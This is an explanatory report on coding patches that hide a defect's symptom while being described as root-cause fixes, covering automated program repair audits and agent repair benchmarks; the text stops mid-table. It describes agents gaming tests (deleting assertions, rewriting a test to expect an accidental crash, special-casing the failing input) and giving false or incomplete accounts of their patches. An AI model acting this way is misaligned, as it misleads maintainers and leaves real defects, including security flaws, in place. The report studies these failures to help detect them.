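# Symptom-suppressing patches presented as root-cause fixes

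## What a symptom-suppressing patch is, and when its explanation is false

A symptom-suppressing patch is a code change that stops the visible sign of a defect without fixing the defect. Programmers have always written such patches, often under time pressure, and machines now write them too. Tools from automated program repair, a research field that took shape around 2009, search for edits that make a failing program pass its tests. Coding agents, language models that read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps, do similar work from a written bug report.

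Along with a patch, an agent gives the maintainer an explanation of what was wrong and what it changed. The explanation may be a final message, a commit message or the description of a pull request (a proposed change that awaits a maintainer's approval). If the patch hides a symptom but the agent describes it as a repair, the defect remains and the maintainer has a reason to stop looking for it.

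Any such case raises three separate questions: whether the patch repairs the cause, whether the explanation is true, and, if it is false, whether the information available to the model showed that.

### Symptoms, causes and oracles

Dependability engineers distinguish failures, errors and faults. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) defines a failure as observed unacceptable behaviour, an error as the incorrect program state that spreads before the failure, and a fault as the underlying cause of that state, in particular incorrect code. Here, "symptom" means the failure, such as a crash, an exception or a failing test. "Root cause" means the fault, in code or in design, that produces the symptom. Repairing the fault removes the symptom for all inputs the fault affects. Monperrus found no settled distinction in the repair literature between repairing failures and repairing faults,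 so "repaired" in a paper may refer to either.

An oracle is the automatic check that determines whether a patch passes. In a test suite, the assertions are the oracle. The test that fails before the patch is the bug oracle, and the tests that already pass are the regression oracle, which detects newly introduced bugs. For security flaws, the oracle is often a proof-of-concept (PoC) input known to trigger the vulnerability. The repairer runs the patched program on the PoC to see whether the program still crashes.

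Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if it passes every test in the suite that validates it, and correct if it has no latent defects and introduces no new ones. A correct patch makes the program behave as it should on all relevant inputs, including untested ones. A plausible patch can be incorrect because a test suite is an incomplete specification, which is the central point of Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury's (2022) survey of program repair. An overfitting patch is a plausible patch that fails on inputs outside the tests used to produce or accept it. Early repair tools produced many such patches.

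Overfitting is a broader category than symptom suppression. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) divides it into incomplete fixing, where the bug remains for some inputs, and regression introduction, where the patch breaks something that worked before. Ghanbari (2019), in *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, adds patches that do both. A plausible patch that suppresses a symptom is an incomplete fix, even if it also breaks something else. A patch that fully repairs the original fault but breaks a neighbouring feature overfits without suppressing a symptom.

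### A constructed example

In an invented example, a server issues a login token at second 1000 with a lifetime of 600 seconds, so the token expires at second 1600. The verifier receives the current time in milliseconds and compares it with 1600 without converting it to seconds.

```python
def issue(id, at, lifetime):
    return Token(id=id, expires_at=at + lifetime)   # seconds

def check_expiry(token, now_ms):
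    if now_ms > token.expires_at:                   # milliseconds against seconds
        raise TokenExpired()

def verify(token, now_ms):
    check_signature(token)
    check_expiry(token, now_ms)
    return True

def test_valid_token():
    token = issue("t1", at=1000, lifetime=600)
    assert verify(token, now_ms=1_300_000)
```

At second 1300, the token has 300 seconds left. The verifier compares the current time in milliseconds (1,300,000) with the expiry time in seconds (1600), so it raises `TokenExpired` and the test fails. The mismatched units are the root cause, and the exception and failed test are the symptom. Here are five patches.

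```python
# Convert the units
def check_expiry(token, now_ms):
    if now_ms / 1000 > token.expires_at:
        raise TokenExpired()

# Catch the exception and accept the token
def verify(token, now_ms):
    check_signature(token)
    try:
        check_expiry(token, now_ms)
    except TokenExpired:
        pass
    return True

# Delete the test's assertion
def test_valid_token():
    token = issue("t1", at=1000, lifetime=600)

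# Special-case the test's token
def verify(token, now_ms):
    check_signature(token)
    if token.id == "t1":
        return True
    check_expiry(token, now_ms)
    return True

# Remove the expiry check
def verify(token, now_ms):
    check_signature(token)
    return True
```

All five patches make the test suite pass. Converting the units fixes the comparison, since 1300 is less than 1600, and no exception is raised. Catching the exception doesn't prevent it from being raised, but the handler discards it. Deleting the assertion removes the only call to `verify`, so the test no longer runs any of the code it was meant to test. The special case returns before the faulty comparison, and the last patch leaves no comparison that could fail.

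Telling them apart requires held-out tests, which the patch's author could not see. Benchmarks often use the developer's test, which the project's maintainers added with their own fix. Two held-out tests are enough here. One presents a different token, `t2`, with the same issue time and lifetime, at second 1200, when the verifier should accept it. The other presents the original token at second 1700, when the verifier should reject it.

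| Patch | Original test: `t1` at 1300, accept | Held-out: `t2` at 1200, accept | Held-out: `t1` at 1700, reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the units | pass | pass | pass |
| Catch the exception | pass | pass | fail |
| Delete the assertion | pass (nothing left to check) | fail | pass |
| Special-case `t1` | pass | fail | fail |
| Remove the check | pass | pass | fail |

Only the unit conversion passes both held-out tests, and both are needed. Catching the exception or removing the check passes the test at second 1200. Deleting the assertion passes the test at second 1700, because a verifier that rejects practically every token also rejects expired ones. The original bug locked legitimate users out, but catching the exception or removing the check lets a stolen token work forever, which is arguably worse.

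Deleting the assertion is unusual because it changes the test oracle and leaves the program as it was. The patch is plausible only under the edited test file, and the test fails again if the original file is restored. This is a clear case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for.

Suppose each of the five patches comes with the sentence "fixed the unit mismatch in token expiry". This is a root-cause claim, a statement in the explanation that the patch has fixed the underlying defect. The claim is true of only one patch, and a reader can't tell which one from the passing test suite.

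### Forms of suppression

Real patches use the same devices, with variations. Some hide or change the signal. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has a language model write wrong fixes on purpose to measure how strict a test is. Its recipes for acting on the signal tell the model to swallow the exception, silence the warning, or catch the error and raise the type that the test expects. Other patches act on the input, using an early return or a stored answer to keep the reported case from reaching the faulty code.

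A third group of patches acts on the bad value after the program has computed it. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes such a patch for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A matrix operation produced the number zero instead of a zero matrix, and the program crashed later. One agent wrapped the stray zeros into matrices in the file where the crash appeared. The paper's own agent, working from an execution trace, changed the addition routine to return a zero matrix. The first patch prevents the reported crash, but the addition routine still returns the wrong object to any other code that uses it.

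In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) had security researchers sort 305 C and C++ patches that had passed every automatic check. The researchers classified 57 as symptom fixes. Some of these added a guard at the crash site or blocked only the reported input. Others tolerated corrupt state instead of preventing it, kept an object in memory so that a stale pointer to it did no harm, or closed one path to the fault and left another open.

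A patch can suppress a symptom through the tests in subtler ways than deleting an assertion. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports a case in which an agent was asked to write tests for pyflwdir, a Python package with a function that computes river depth. The agent's first version of one test required a `ValueError` with a clear message when the caller left out necessary inputs. When the test ran, the function instead raised a `TypeError` because it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent then rewrote the test to require the `TypeError`, so the suite, which reported 59 passing tests, documented an accidental crash as the expected behaviour.

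A bad patch can also pass without any tampering if the oracle was too loose from the start. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a web framework, where calling `flush()` on an output wrapper failed to flush the underlying stream. The project's test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then asserts that the underlying stream received at least one flush. An agent running on a Qwen model added a flush to the `write` method and reported a fix. Explicit calls to `flush()` still did nothing, but the writes before and after them satisfied the assertion. When Gao cleared the recorded events after the write and then called `flush()` by itself, the patch failed. The patch also introduced a crash for outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. One patch on one issue can't establish how often this happens,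 but it shows that a patch can pass an unmodified official test and still leave the requested operation broken.

### When a guard is the right fix

The form of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it only suppresses a symptom, because many correct repairs are guards. Some instructions to agents nevertheless judge edits by their form. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), for example, forbids catching and ignoring exceptions, clamping or defaulting outputs, and special-casing the failing example. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't work as a definition. The raters of Wang, Basque and colleagues judged 248 patches to be root-cause fixes and 57 to be symptom fixes. The most common kind of root-cause fix was a bound check (85 patches), which can look much like the most common kind of symptom fix, a guard at the crash site (20 patches).

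A patch's location also doesn't determine whether it fixes the root cause. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, points out that one root cause can have several valid fix locations. For example, a programmer can correct a bad initialisation where it happens or insert an assignment later. In the token example, storing the expiry time in milliseconds when the token is issued would work as well as converting the clock when the token is verified.

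A better test is whether a correct program could reach, at that point in the code, the condition that the guard or handler intercepts. If it could, the code there has to deal with the condition, and the guard is right if it does what the specification requires. If only the fault can produce the condition, the guard is hiding the fault, unless it is placed where the bad state would first arise and prevents that state for every affected input.

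Tokens do expire, so a login page that catches `TokenExpired` and asks the user to sign in again is handling the exception correctly. A verifier that catches the same exception and accepts the token is mishandling it. In the Django case, agents running on another model, Devstral, produced a working repair that contains a guard. The repair forwards the flush only if the underlying output supports one, and the guard belongs there because some outputs legitimately do not.

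A harder case from Wang, Basque and colleagues concerns libxml2, a library that parses XML. One function moves the parser's cursor back by a byte. After the parser has halted, the cursor may already be at the start of its buffer, in which case the step takes it outside. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Kumushi, the agent that the paper presents, both edited the same spot. Codex added a check that returns early if the parser's status flag is "end of file", but this leaves the step unprotected on any path that arrives before the flag changes. Kumushi limited the step to the distance available, which keeps the cursor inside the buffer on every path. By the test above, Kumushi's patch is the repair, even though it looks like the clamping that the prompt forbids.

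The test requires someone to know the intended behaviour, which is sometimes in dispute. Long and Rinard concede that whether a patch corrects a defect can be "not even well defined". The maintainers' own fix does not settle the matter either. Wang, Basque and colleagues told their raters to treat it only as a reference, since developers' fixes often address only the symptom too. Pairs of raters worked from a reconstruction of each bug and agreed on 81 per cent of the labels for Codex's patches and 86 per cent for Kumushi's. Trained people can thus apply the distinction fairly consistently, though they will still disagree about a good number of patches.

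### Accurate and false explanations

Whether the patch repairs the cause and whether the explanation is true are independent, which gives four combinations. The entries use the token example.

| | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch repairs the cause | Units converted: "The verifier compared milliseconds with seconds; it now converts first." | Units converted: "Extended the token lifetime, which was too short." |
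| Patch suppresses the symptom | Exception caught: "Stopgap: accepts expired tokens. The unit mismatch is still there." | Exception caught: "Fixed the unit mismatch in token expiry." |

The bottom-left cell is a stopgap that is disclosed as one. Accepting expired tokens may still be a terrible idea, but the maintainer can see what the patch does and refuse it, or merge it for one night and open a ticket. In the top-right cell, the program works but the explanation misleads whoever has to maintain it next. Gao's study gives a reason to keep that cell, because it found that model-generated notes about repairs could contain false explanations and that a successful repair did not guarantee a correct one. This report is about the bottom-right cell, where a patch suppresses the symptom and is presented as a root-cause fix.

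Some explanations make no claim about the root cause. For example, "The token test passes now" is accurate for all five patches. A hurried reader may read a root-cause claim into it, but the sentence misleads only by omission. Researchers counting false claims have to decide beforehand whether to include such sentences.

### Three origins of a false root-cause claim

A false claim of repair can result from a misdiagnosis, an inaccurate description of the patch, or an undisclosed shortcut. The diff (the record of which lines changed) and a few good tests can show that the claim is false. Identifying which of the three causes is responsible requires the record of the run, including any reasoning text the model produced.

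In a misdiagnosis, the model misunderstands the bug and faithfully reports its mistaken reasoning. Suppose the agent wrongly attributes the rejected token to clocks that disagree between two servers, catches the exception, and reports, as it believes, that it has fixed the clock drift. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) calls the underlying mistake a faulty claim, which it defines as a statement about the task in a model's reasoning that is contradicted by the task description, the original repository or other authoritative evidence. It can be a wrong explanation of a bug, or a false belief about what some mechanism achieves. In one case from the paper, an agent reasoned that the existing code already handled every numbered e-mail field in a record, when it handled only the first two, and built an incorrect patch on that belief. Evidence against a misdiagnosis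 is usually available to the agent in the repository, but the agent has not recognised it as such.

Misdescription is a mismatch between the agent's explanation and its diff. For example, the agent plans to convert the units, ends up catching the exception because the conversion broke something else, and then summarises the plan. Or it paraphrases the title of the bug report, "unit mismatch in token expiry", with "fixed" in front. Its diagnosis may have been sound. Wang, Huang and colleagues deliberately exclude statements about the agent's own edits from the definition of faulty claims they use, so a count based on that definition would miss misdescriptions. The agent could have known its description was false by rereading the diff it wrote.

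In an undisclosed shortcut, the model writes somewhere in the record, perhaps in its reasoning text or a note between steps, that the edit only gets the test to pass, but its final message omits this and claims a repair. "Registered" is the cautious word for such a case because it refers to what is in the record and doesn't assume awareness. A written acknowledgement shows that the model registered the shortcut, but the lack of one doesn't show that it failed to, because a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what it computes.

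Misdescription can be hard to distinguish from an undisclosed shortcut. In another case from Wang, Basque and colleagues, Codex was repairing a memory overrun in libsndfile, an audio library. In its reasoning, Codex stated the correct upstream condition, that the data in each block must be a whole multiple of four bytes per channel. Checking this would have let the program reject a malformed file at the outset. After reading more of the surrounding code, Codex kept only a minimum-size check from that condition and guarded the writes at the crash site. The paper attributes the change to irrelevant code crowding the model's context. If a message claiming a root-cause repair had followed, the record would show that Codex had formulated the right check, but not that it had recognized its own patch as a lesser substitute. Without evidence of that recognition, the claim would count as misdescription.

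## Manual audits of repair tools before language models

In the libsndfile case, Codex left reasoning text that anyone can examine. The repair tools of the 2010s printed a diff with no explanation of the bug, so the only question about their patches is whether they fix the cause. Between 2015 and 2018, several groups of researchers investigated this question and found that the patches usually did not. In the main studies, the researchers read the patches one at a time.

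### Generate-and-validate repair

Most of these tools used a method called generate-and-validate repair. A programmer supplies a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. The tool ranks the program's statements by how likely they seem to be faulty. In the version Long and Rinard describe, a statement ranks higher if more failing tests and fewer passing tests run it, and if it runs late in the failing executions. The tool then edits the top-ranked statements to produce candidate patches, applies each candidate and runs the tests. It keeps only the candidates that pass every test.

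GenProg, which dates from 2009, is the best-known example. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) describes its edits as random deletions, additions and replacements of nodes in the program's syntax tree. GenProg inserts only code copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that the programmer has probably already written the missing statement somewhere. This is a severe restriction, because an earlier study of more than 7,000 human commits had found that existing lines alone could supply only 3 to 17 per cent of them.

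GenProg uses a genetic algorithm that scores each variant of a program by the number of tests it passes and builds new variants from the high scorers. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that these scores help little because most defects in GenProg's benchmark have a single failing test. The unpatched program already passes every other test, so a partial repair scores no better than no edit, and the search can easily become random. RSRepair, which tries edits at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials.

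### The odds of returning a correct patch

Suppose k candidates in the search space pass the whole test suite and c of them are correct. A search in random order is equally likely to reach any of the k first, so the first patch it returns is correct with probability c/k. Candidates that fail the tests slow the search but don't change this probability. If c is at least 1, a developer who reads the passing patches in random order will read (k + 1)/(c + 1) of them, on average, to reach a correct one.

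With an incomplete test suite, k can be far larger than c. Long and Rinard measured both numbers for their tools SPR and Prophet on 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. For 45 of the defects, no version of the search space contained a correct patch, which makes the probability zero. For the other 24, they ran each tool for up to 12 hours per defect and judged every patch that passed.

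One of the 24 is a defect in libtiff, a library for TIFF images. Prophet found 1,703 plausible patches for it, of which one was correct. A random search would have had about a 0.06 per cent chance of returning the correct patch first, and a developer reading the patches in random order would have had to read 852 on average to find it. The table lists this defect with four others from the same configuration of Prophet.

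| Defect | Plausible patches (k) | Correct patches (c) | c/k | Position of the first correct patch in Prophet's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff-d13be7 | 1,703 | 1 | 0.06% | 1 |
| php-309688 | 92 | 1 | 1.1% | 83 |
| fbc-5458 | 47 | 2 | 4.3% | 1 |
| php-309892 | 26 | 4 | 15.4% | 1 |
| php-310991 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The strength of the test suite accounts for much of the variation. The PHP interpreter had 8,471 tests, and no other program in the benchmark had more than 773. For the 13 PHP defects, Prophet found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct. For the 11 defects in the other programs, it found 2,564 plausible patches, of which only 7 were correct. When Long and Rinard enlarged the search space by letting Prophet build more elaborate conditions, the plausible patches outside PHP rose to 10,968 and the correct ones fell to 6, because the extra candidates used up the 12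 hours.

The formula assumes a random order, but a tool with information beyond the tests can do better. Prophet ranks candidates with a statistical model of patches written by human developers. The first patch it returned was correct for 15 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch in its standard search space. However, in the case shown in the second row of the table, it ranked the correct patch 83rd out of 92.

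Wrong patches that pass the tests are so often suppressions because deleting code is easy. A deletion takes one edit, is possible almost anywhere, and requires no knowledge of what the code should have done. If a failing test runs a piece of code that hardly any passing test depends on, removing that code makes the suite pass. In the token example, removing the expiry check worked because no test used an expired token.

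### The 2015 audit and Kali

Published results for the early tools looked impressive. The 2012 evaluation of GenProg had "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs" in its title. RSRepair's developers reported patches for all 24 defects they tried, a subset of GenProg's 55. For AE, a related tool that tries to avoid testing equivalent candidate patches twice, the reported figure was 54 of the 105.

Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches, applied them, and compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. Most patches failed even on the inputs that the tools had used to accept them. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches, 44 of the 120 RSRepair patches they analysed, and 27 of AE's 54 were plausible, meaning that they produced correct outputs for those inputs. The test scripts were at fault. For libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, not what it had written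 to the image file. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran that script on the patched interpreter. The harness also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so if a patch broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script, the harness would count this as a pass.

The team then judged the plausible patches by hand and checked their verdicts against the developers' fixes. For each incorrect patch, they had a test that exposed the remaining defect. They write that correct behaviour was clear for every defect, so few of these verdicts should be subjective. Five of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct.

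| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

The last column counts patches whose only effect is to remove a statement or block, or to exit a function or the program early. Many looked more complicated as written. Qi and colleagues noticed this pattern and built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or always be false, or inserts an early return. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try per defect, while the older tools seem to have had tens of thousands, and it did at least as well as any of them. This result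 makes it hard to argue that the older tools' plausible patches showed much ability to repair programs.

Some of the deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back an old vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code. In fbc, a BASIC compiler, the patches removed an overly strict check that guarded against a buffer overflow. Both test suites covered a case where the check fired wrongly, but not one where it needed to fire. Other patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, or stopped a memory error by never freeing the memory.

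Deletion is sometimes the right repair, though. For two of the three defects that Kali fixed correctly, the developers had also just deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues recommended using even the incorrect patches as clues to a defect's location, which is sensible as long as nobody merges them. A deletion that makes a failing test pass is often close to the fault, and many of Kali's patches changed the same line or function as the developer's fix.

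Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran the searches that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. In the terms used above, the stronger suite reduced k to zero, and for most of these defects c had probably been zero from the start. Qi and colleagues also acknowledged that GenProg's search might be too inefficient to reach a correct patch where one existed.

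The audit used a benchmark that GenProg's developers had assembled to be large and realistic, so the auditors are unlikely to have picked cases that would make the tools look bad. However, 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality, so Long and Rinard later used only the other 69.

In this audit, the claim that bugs were fixed came from the researchers, not from the tools' output. The researchers took a passing test suite as proof of repair, and later papers repeated the figure of 55. Other research groups of the period suppressed symptoms openly. Failure-oblivious computing, for example, discards writes outside a block of memory and makes up values for reads outside it, so that a server survives a bad input and can handle the next one. Its developers presented it as a way to keep programs running, so it belongs with the disclosed stopgaps.

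### Other programs, other tools

One could object that the 2015 audit covered only one set of C programs with poor tests. Martinez and colleagues repeated the audit on 224 Java bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs. The four libraries containing these bugs had more than 12,000 tests in total. The team ran jGenProg and jKali, their own Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, another of their tools, which repairs faulty conditions by solving for an expression that satisfies the tests.

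The three tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs. One researcher compared each patch with the developer's fix and then defended the verdict to a colleague, and they marked the patch as undecided if any doubt remained. The work took more than ten full days. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, nearly three quarters of the total, and left 12 undecided. jGenProg produced five of the correct patches, and for four bugs it was the only one of the three tools to produce a correct repair.

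A bug in Commons Math, a mathematics library, shows how a patch that only suppressed a symptom could pass the tests. A method that draws random samples created an array of the wrong type and threw an exception when storing a sample in it. The developers fixed the bug by changing the array's type, whereas the repair tool jKali deleted the line that stores the sample. The method then returned an empty array of the right length, and the test passed because it checked only that the length was 1. Martinez and colleagues counted 21 bugs for which the tests were this weak.

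Their study stopped each tool at its first patch, so it may have missed correct patches that would have come later. It also did not measure how often independent raters would agree.

Smith and colleagues (2015) used independent test suites instead. By Long and Rinard's account, they ran GenProg and RSRepair on small student programs, accepted patches using one suite and checked them with another. The patches typically failed the second suite. Le and colleagues (2018) measured overfitting on two benchmarks of C programs, IntroClass and CodeFlaws. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that they found 73 to 81 per cent of patches to be overfitting. Overfitting is broader than suppression, so these percentages are at best an upper limit on the share of patches that suppress symptoms. The count of deletions in the 2015 manual audit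 comes closer to measuring suppression.

Researchers who judge patches by reading them sometimes make mistakes. Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches from 14 tools, along with the labels earlier researchers had given them, and tested the patches automatically. Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 10 were overfitting. Researchers also disagreed about a patch that three tools had produced for a bug in JFreeChart, a charting library. One team called it correct, one called it overfitting, and Martinez and colleagues left it undecided. Independent annotators then judged it overfitting. When Ye and colleagues wrote to the two teams that had not accepted the patch, both agreed that it was correct. Errors of this kind matter when comparing two tools with similar scores, but they are much too small to overturn a finding that most plausible patches from the early tools were wrong.

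### Attempts to filter out bad patches

When tests accept incorrect patches, a repair tool can run a second check before it shows a patch. Tan and colleagues (2016) compiled anti-patterns, which are code structures typical of incorrect patches, so that a tool could reject any candidate that matched one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, tested seven anti-patterns on 139 Java patches, 110 of them incorrect and 29 correct. The anti-patterns rejected 27 of the incorrect patches and one correct patch. Filtering by edit size worked no better. It would have had to discard two thirds of the correct patches to remove as many incorrect ones as Xiong and colleagues' own method did.

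Software can easily generate more test inputs for checking patches, but it can't in general produce the correct outputs to go with them. Some filters therefore look only for behaviour that is wrong in any program, such as a crash. Opad, a filter of this type for C programs, rejects patches that introduce new crashes or memory errors. Xiong and colleagues found that a Java adaptation of Opad caught none of the 110 incorrect patches with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and 3 with up to 50. They attributed this to Java's built-in protection against memory errors. Opad probably also misses suppressions because a patch that stops an exception by skipping the work is unlikely to cause a new one.

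Another way to check a patch is to test it against the expected outputs from the developer's fix. Ye and colleagues generated nearly 4.5 million tests from human-written patches and caught 274 (72 per cent) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled overfitting. They also rejected 6 correct patches. This is a good way to grade repair tools, but it only works on bugs that a human has already fixed.

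Xiong and colleagues wanted a filter that would work without a known fix. They reasoned that a correct patch should leave the behaviour of passing tests nearly unchanged and change the behaviour of failing ones. They recorded the sequence of statements each test executes before and after the patch, and found the longest common subsequence of the two runs. The distance between the runs is 1 minus the length of that subsequence divided by the length of the longer run. For example, if the runs have ten and nine statements and their longest common subsequence has eight, the distance is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. The filter rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least the average distance for the failing tests.

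jKali patched a JFreeChart bug in which drawing a chart with no data threw an exception. The patch made the drawing method return immediately. The tests all passed because they checked only that no exception occurred, but the method no longer drew anything. The filter rejects the patch because a test that used to draw a chart now skips the whole method, which is a large change in its execution.

The existing tests can also be too few to reveal a change. Nopol prevented an exception in Commons Lang, a Java utility library, by making a whole loop depend on a parameter named `repeat`, which happened to be true in every passing test and false in every failing one. Xiong and colleagues therefore generated new inputs and guessed whether each should pass or fail by finding the existing test with the most similar execution. An input with `repeat` set to false and otherwise harmless data would run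 like a passing test on the original program, and the patch would visibly change how it ran.

The filter blocked 62 of the 110 incorrect patches, or 56.3 per cent, and none of the 29 correct ones. Without the generated inputs, it blocked 54 incorrect patches. It did better than the other filters in the comparison, but 48 incorrect patches still passed, so most of the remaining patches were wrong. The result on correct patches is less secure than it sounds, because more than half of the 29 came from a single tool, and the filter rejected 16 of 194 fixes by human developers when Xiong and colleagues tested it on them. All 16 changed the program's control flow substantially, as thorough repairs often do.

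The filter's rule also misses patches that suppress the symptom by special-casing the failing test's input. Such a patch changes the failing run and hardly affects the others, and the rule accepts patches that do this. In a program of realistic size, the patch that lets token `t1` through before the expiry check would very likely pass the filter.

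## Benchmarks that test a patch beyond the reported failure

Martinez and colleagues judged their patches by reading them, which is slow. Since 2025, several research groups have automated much of that work. In each of their benchmarks, an agent tries to repair a set of known bugs, and the usual oracle accepts some of the patches. The researchers then apply stricter checks and report how many of the accepted patches fail.

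These benchmarks report the gap in different ways, so their figures are easy to misread. Suppose the usual oracle accepts a patch for a share p of all tasks, and the patch also passes the stricter checks for a share s of all tasks. The gap is p − s percentage points, the usual oracle inflates the solve rate by a factor of p/s, and an accepted patch fails the stricter checks with probability (p − s)/p. If p is 90 per cent and s is 60 per cent, the gap is 30 points, the factor is 1.5, and one accepted patch in three fails the stricter checks. Maintainers mostly see patches that already pass, so the probability that an accepted patch fails matters most to them.

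An early study of this kind, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), re-examined SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed when they fixed the issue. The researchers ran the projects' other tests on accepted patches from three repair tools, and on average 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the maintainers' fix, and found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 per cent. Many such differences are harmless or debatable. The researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that SWE-bench overstated the tools' solve rates by about six percentage points.

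One of the incorrect patches is for SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point at coordinates 1 and 2 raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the input. The maintainers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is known to be non-zero. The patch from a tool called CodeStory skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

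### Competition patches under manual review

Most of the later benchmarks concern security flaws, where a patch is usually judged by whether it blocks a single proof-of-concept exploit. *P2Patch* (2026) tests patches further by searching for more exploits after each repair. In 41 per cent of runs, the repairer produced a patch that blocked the original exploit but was later bypassed by another input for the same vulnerability.

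The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a stronger check. They scored each patch against the crashing inputs of all the teams, and the patch also had to preserve the program's functionality. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. Security experts had written most of the 63 planted vulnerabilities by hand, so that models would not have seen them in training.

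Many wrong patches still pass automatic checks like these. In *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reviewers manually examined patches that had passed automatic validation and rejected 20 of the 53 by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or 37.7 per cent. This review appears to be the source of the "16% to 38%" range that *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the same paper and applies to Claude Code and the winning entrant, Team Atlanta. Another agent in the review exceeded that range, with 26 of its 57 validated patches rejected, or 45.6 per cent.

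*PatchIsland* (2026) breaks down one system's results from the final. The organisers confirmed 31 of its 42 patches as correct, including 27 of the 28 for vulnerabilities they had planted but only 4 of the 14 for unintended ones. Some of the correct patches fixed more than the crash reports required. In shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, the crashing input exposed a fault in one branch of a `switch` statement, and the patch also repaired two other branches with undetected vulnerabilities.

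### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues wanted to catch such errors without manually reviewing every patch. They started with SEC-bench, an existing benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It accepts any patch that stops a single PoC. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of its tasks.

They distrusted this figure for two reasons. On average, about a quarter of the patches by three agents closely resembled the developers' historical fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. The agents also tended to edit functions on the crash stack, the list of active functions that a program built with a sanitizer (instrumentation that detects memory errors) prints when it fails. Of the Codex patches, 81 per cent changed a function on that list. The developers had fixed 92 of the vulnerabilities outside the functions on the crash stack, yet 64 per cent of Codex's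 patches for these still changed a function on the stack and passed the PoC.

PatchBench therefore contains only vulnerabilities whose developers made their fix outside the crash stack. Shen and colleagues also require the fix to be some distance from the crash. They record the set of functions active when the program first reaches the site of the fix, F_p, and the set active at the crash, F_c, and compute the overlap

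ρ = |F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c|.

They keep a vulnerability if ρ is at most one half. For example, if four functions are active at the fix, six at the crash and two at both, ρ is 2/8, so they keep the vulnerability. To reduce memorisation, they transplant each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrite the code around it. They then check by hand that the reference patch for the new version repairs the root cause. The benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects. For the three agents they measured, the share of apparently memorised patches falls to between 0 and 1.4 per cent.

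The stricter checks use fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows the same route through the program and branches off at different points. A general-purpose fuzzer then explores more widely. Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the reference version form the crashing set, and those that crash neither form the benign set. The fuzzer that starts from the PoC found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the general-purpose one.

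To solve a task, a patch must stop every crashing input from triggering a memory error, without causing new memory errors on benign inputs. The program's output on benign inputs, such as decoded values or generated files, must match that of the reference version. The patch must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes. The table gives results for seven of the 11 agents and the average for all 11, as percentages of tasks. OpenHands is an open-source agent framework, and Atlantis and RoboDuck are AIxCC finalists.

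| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Preserves behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
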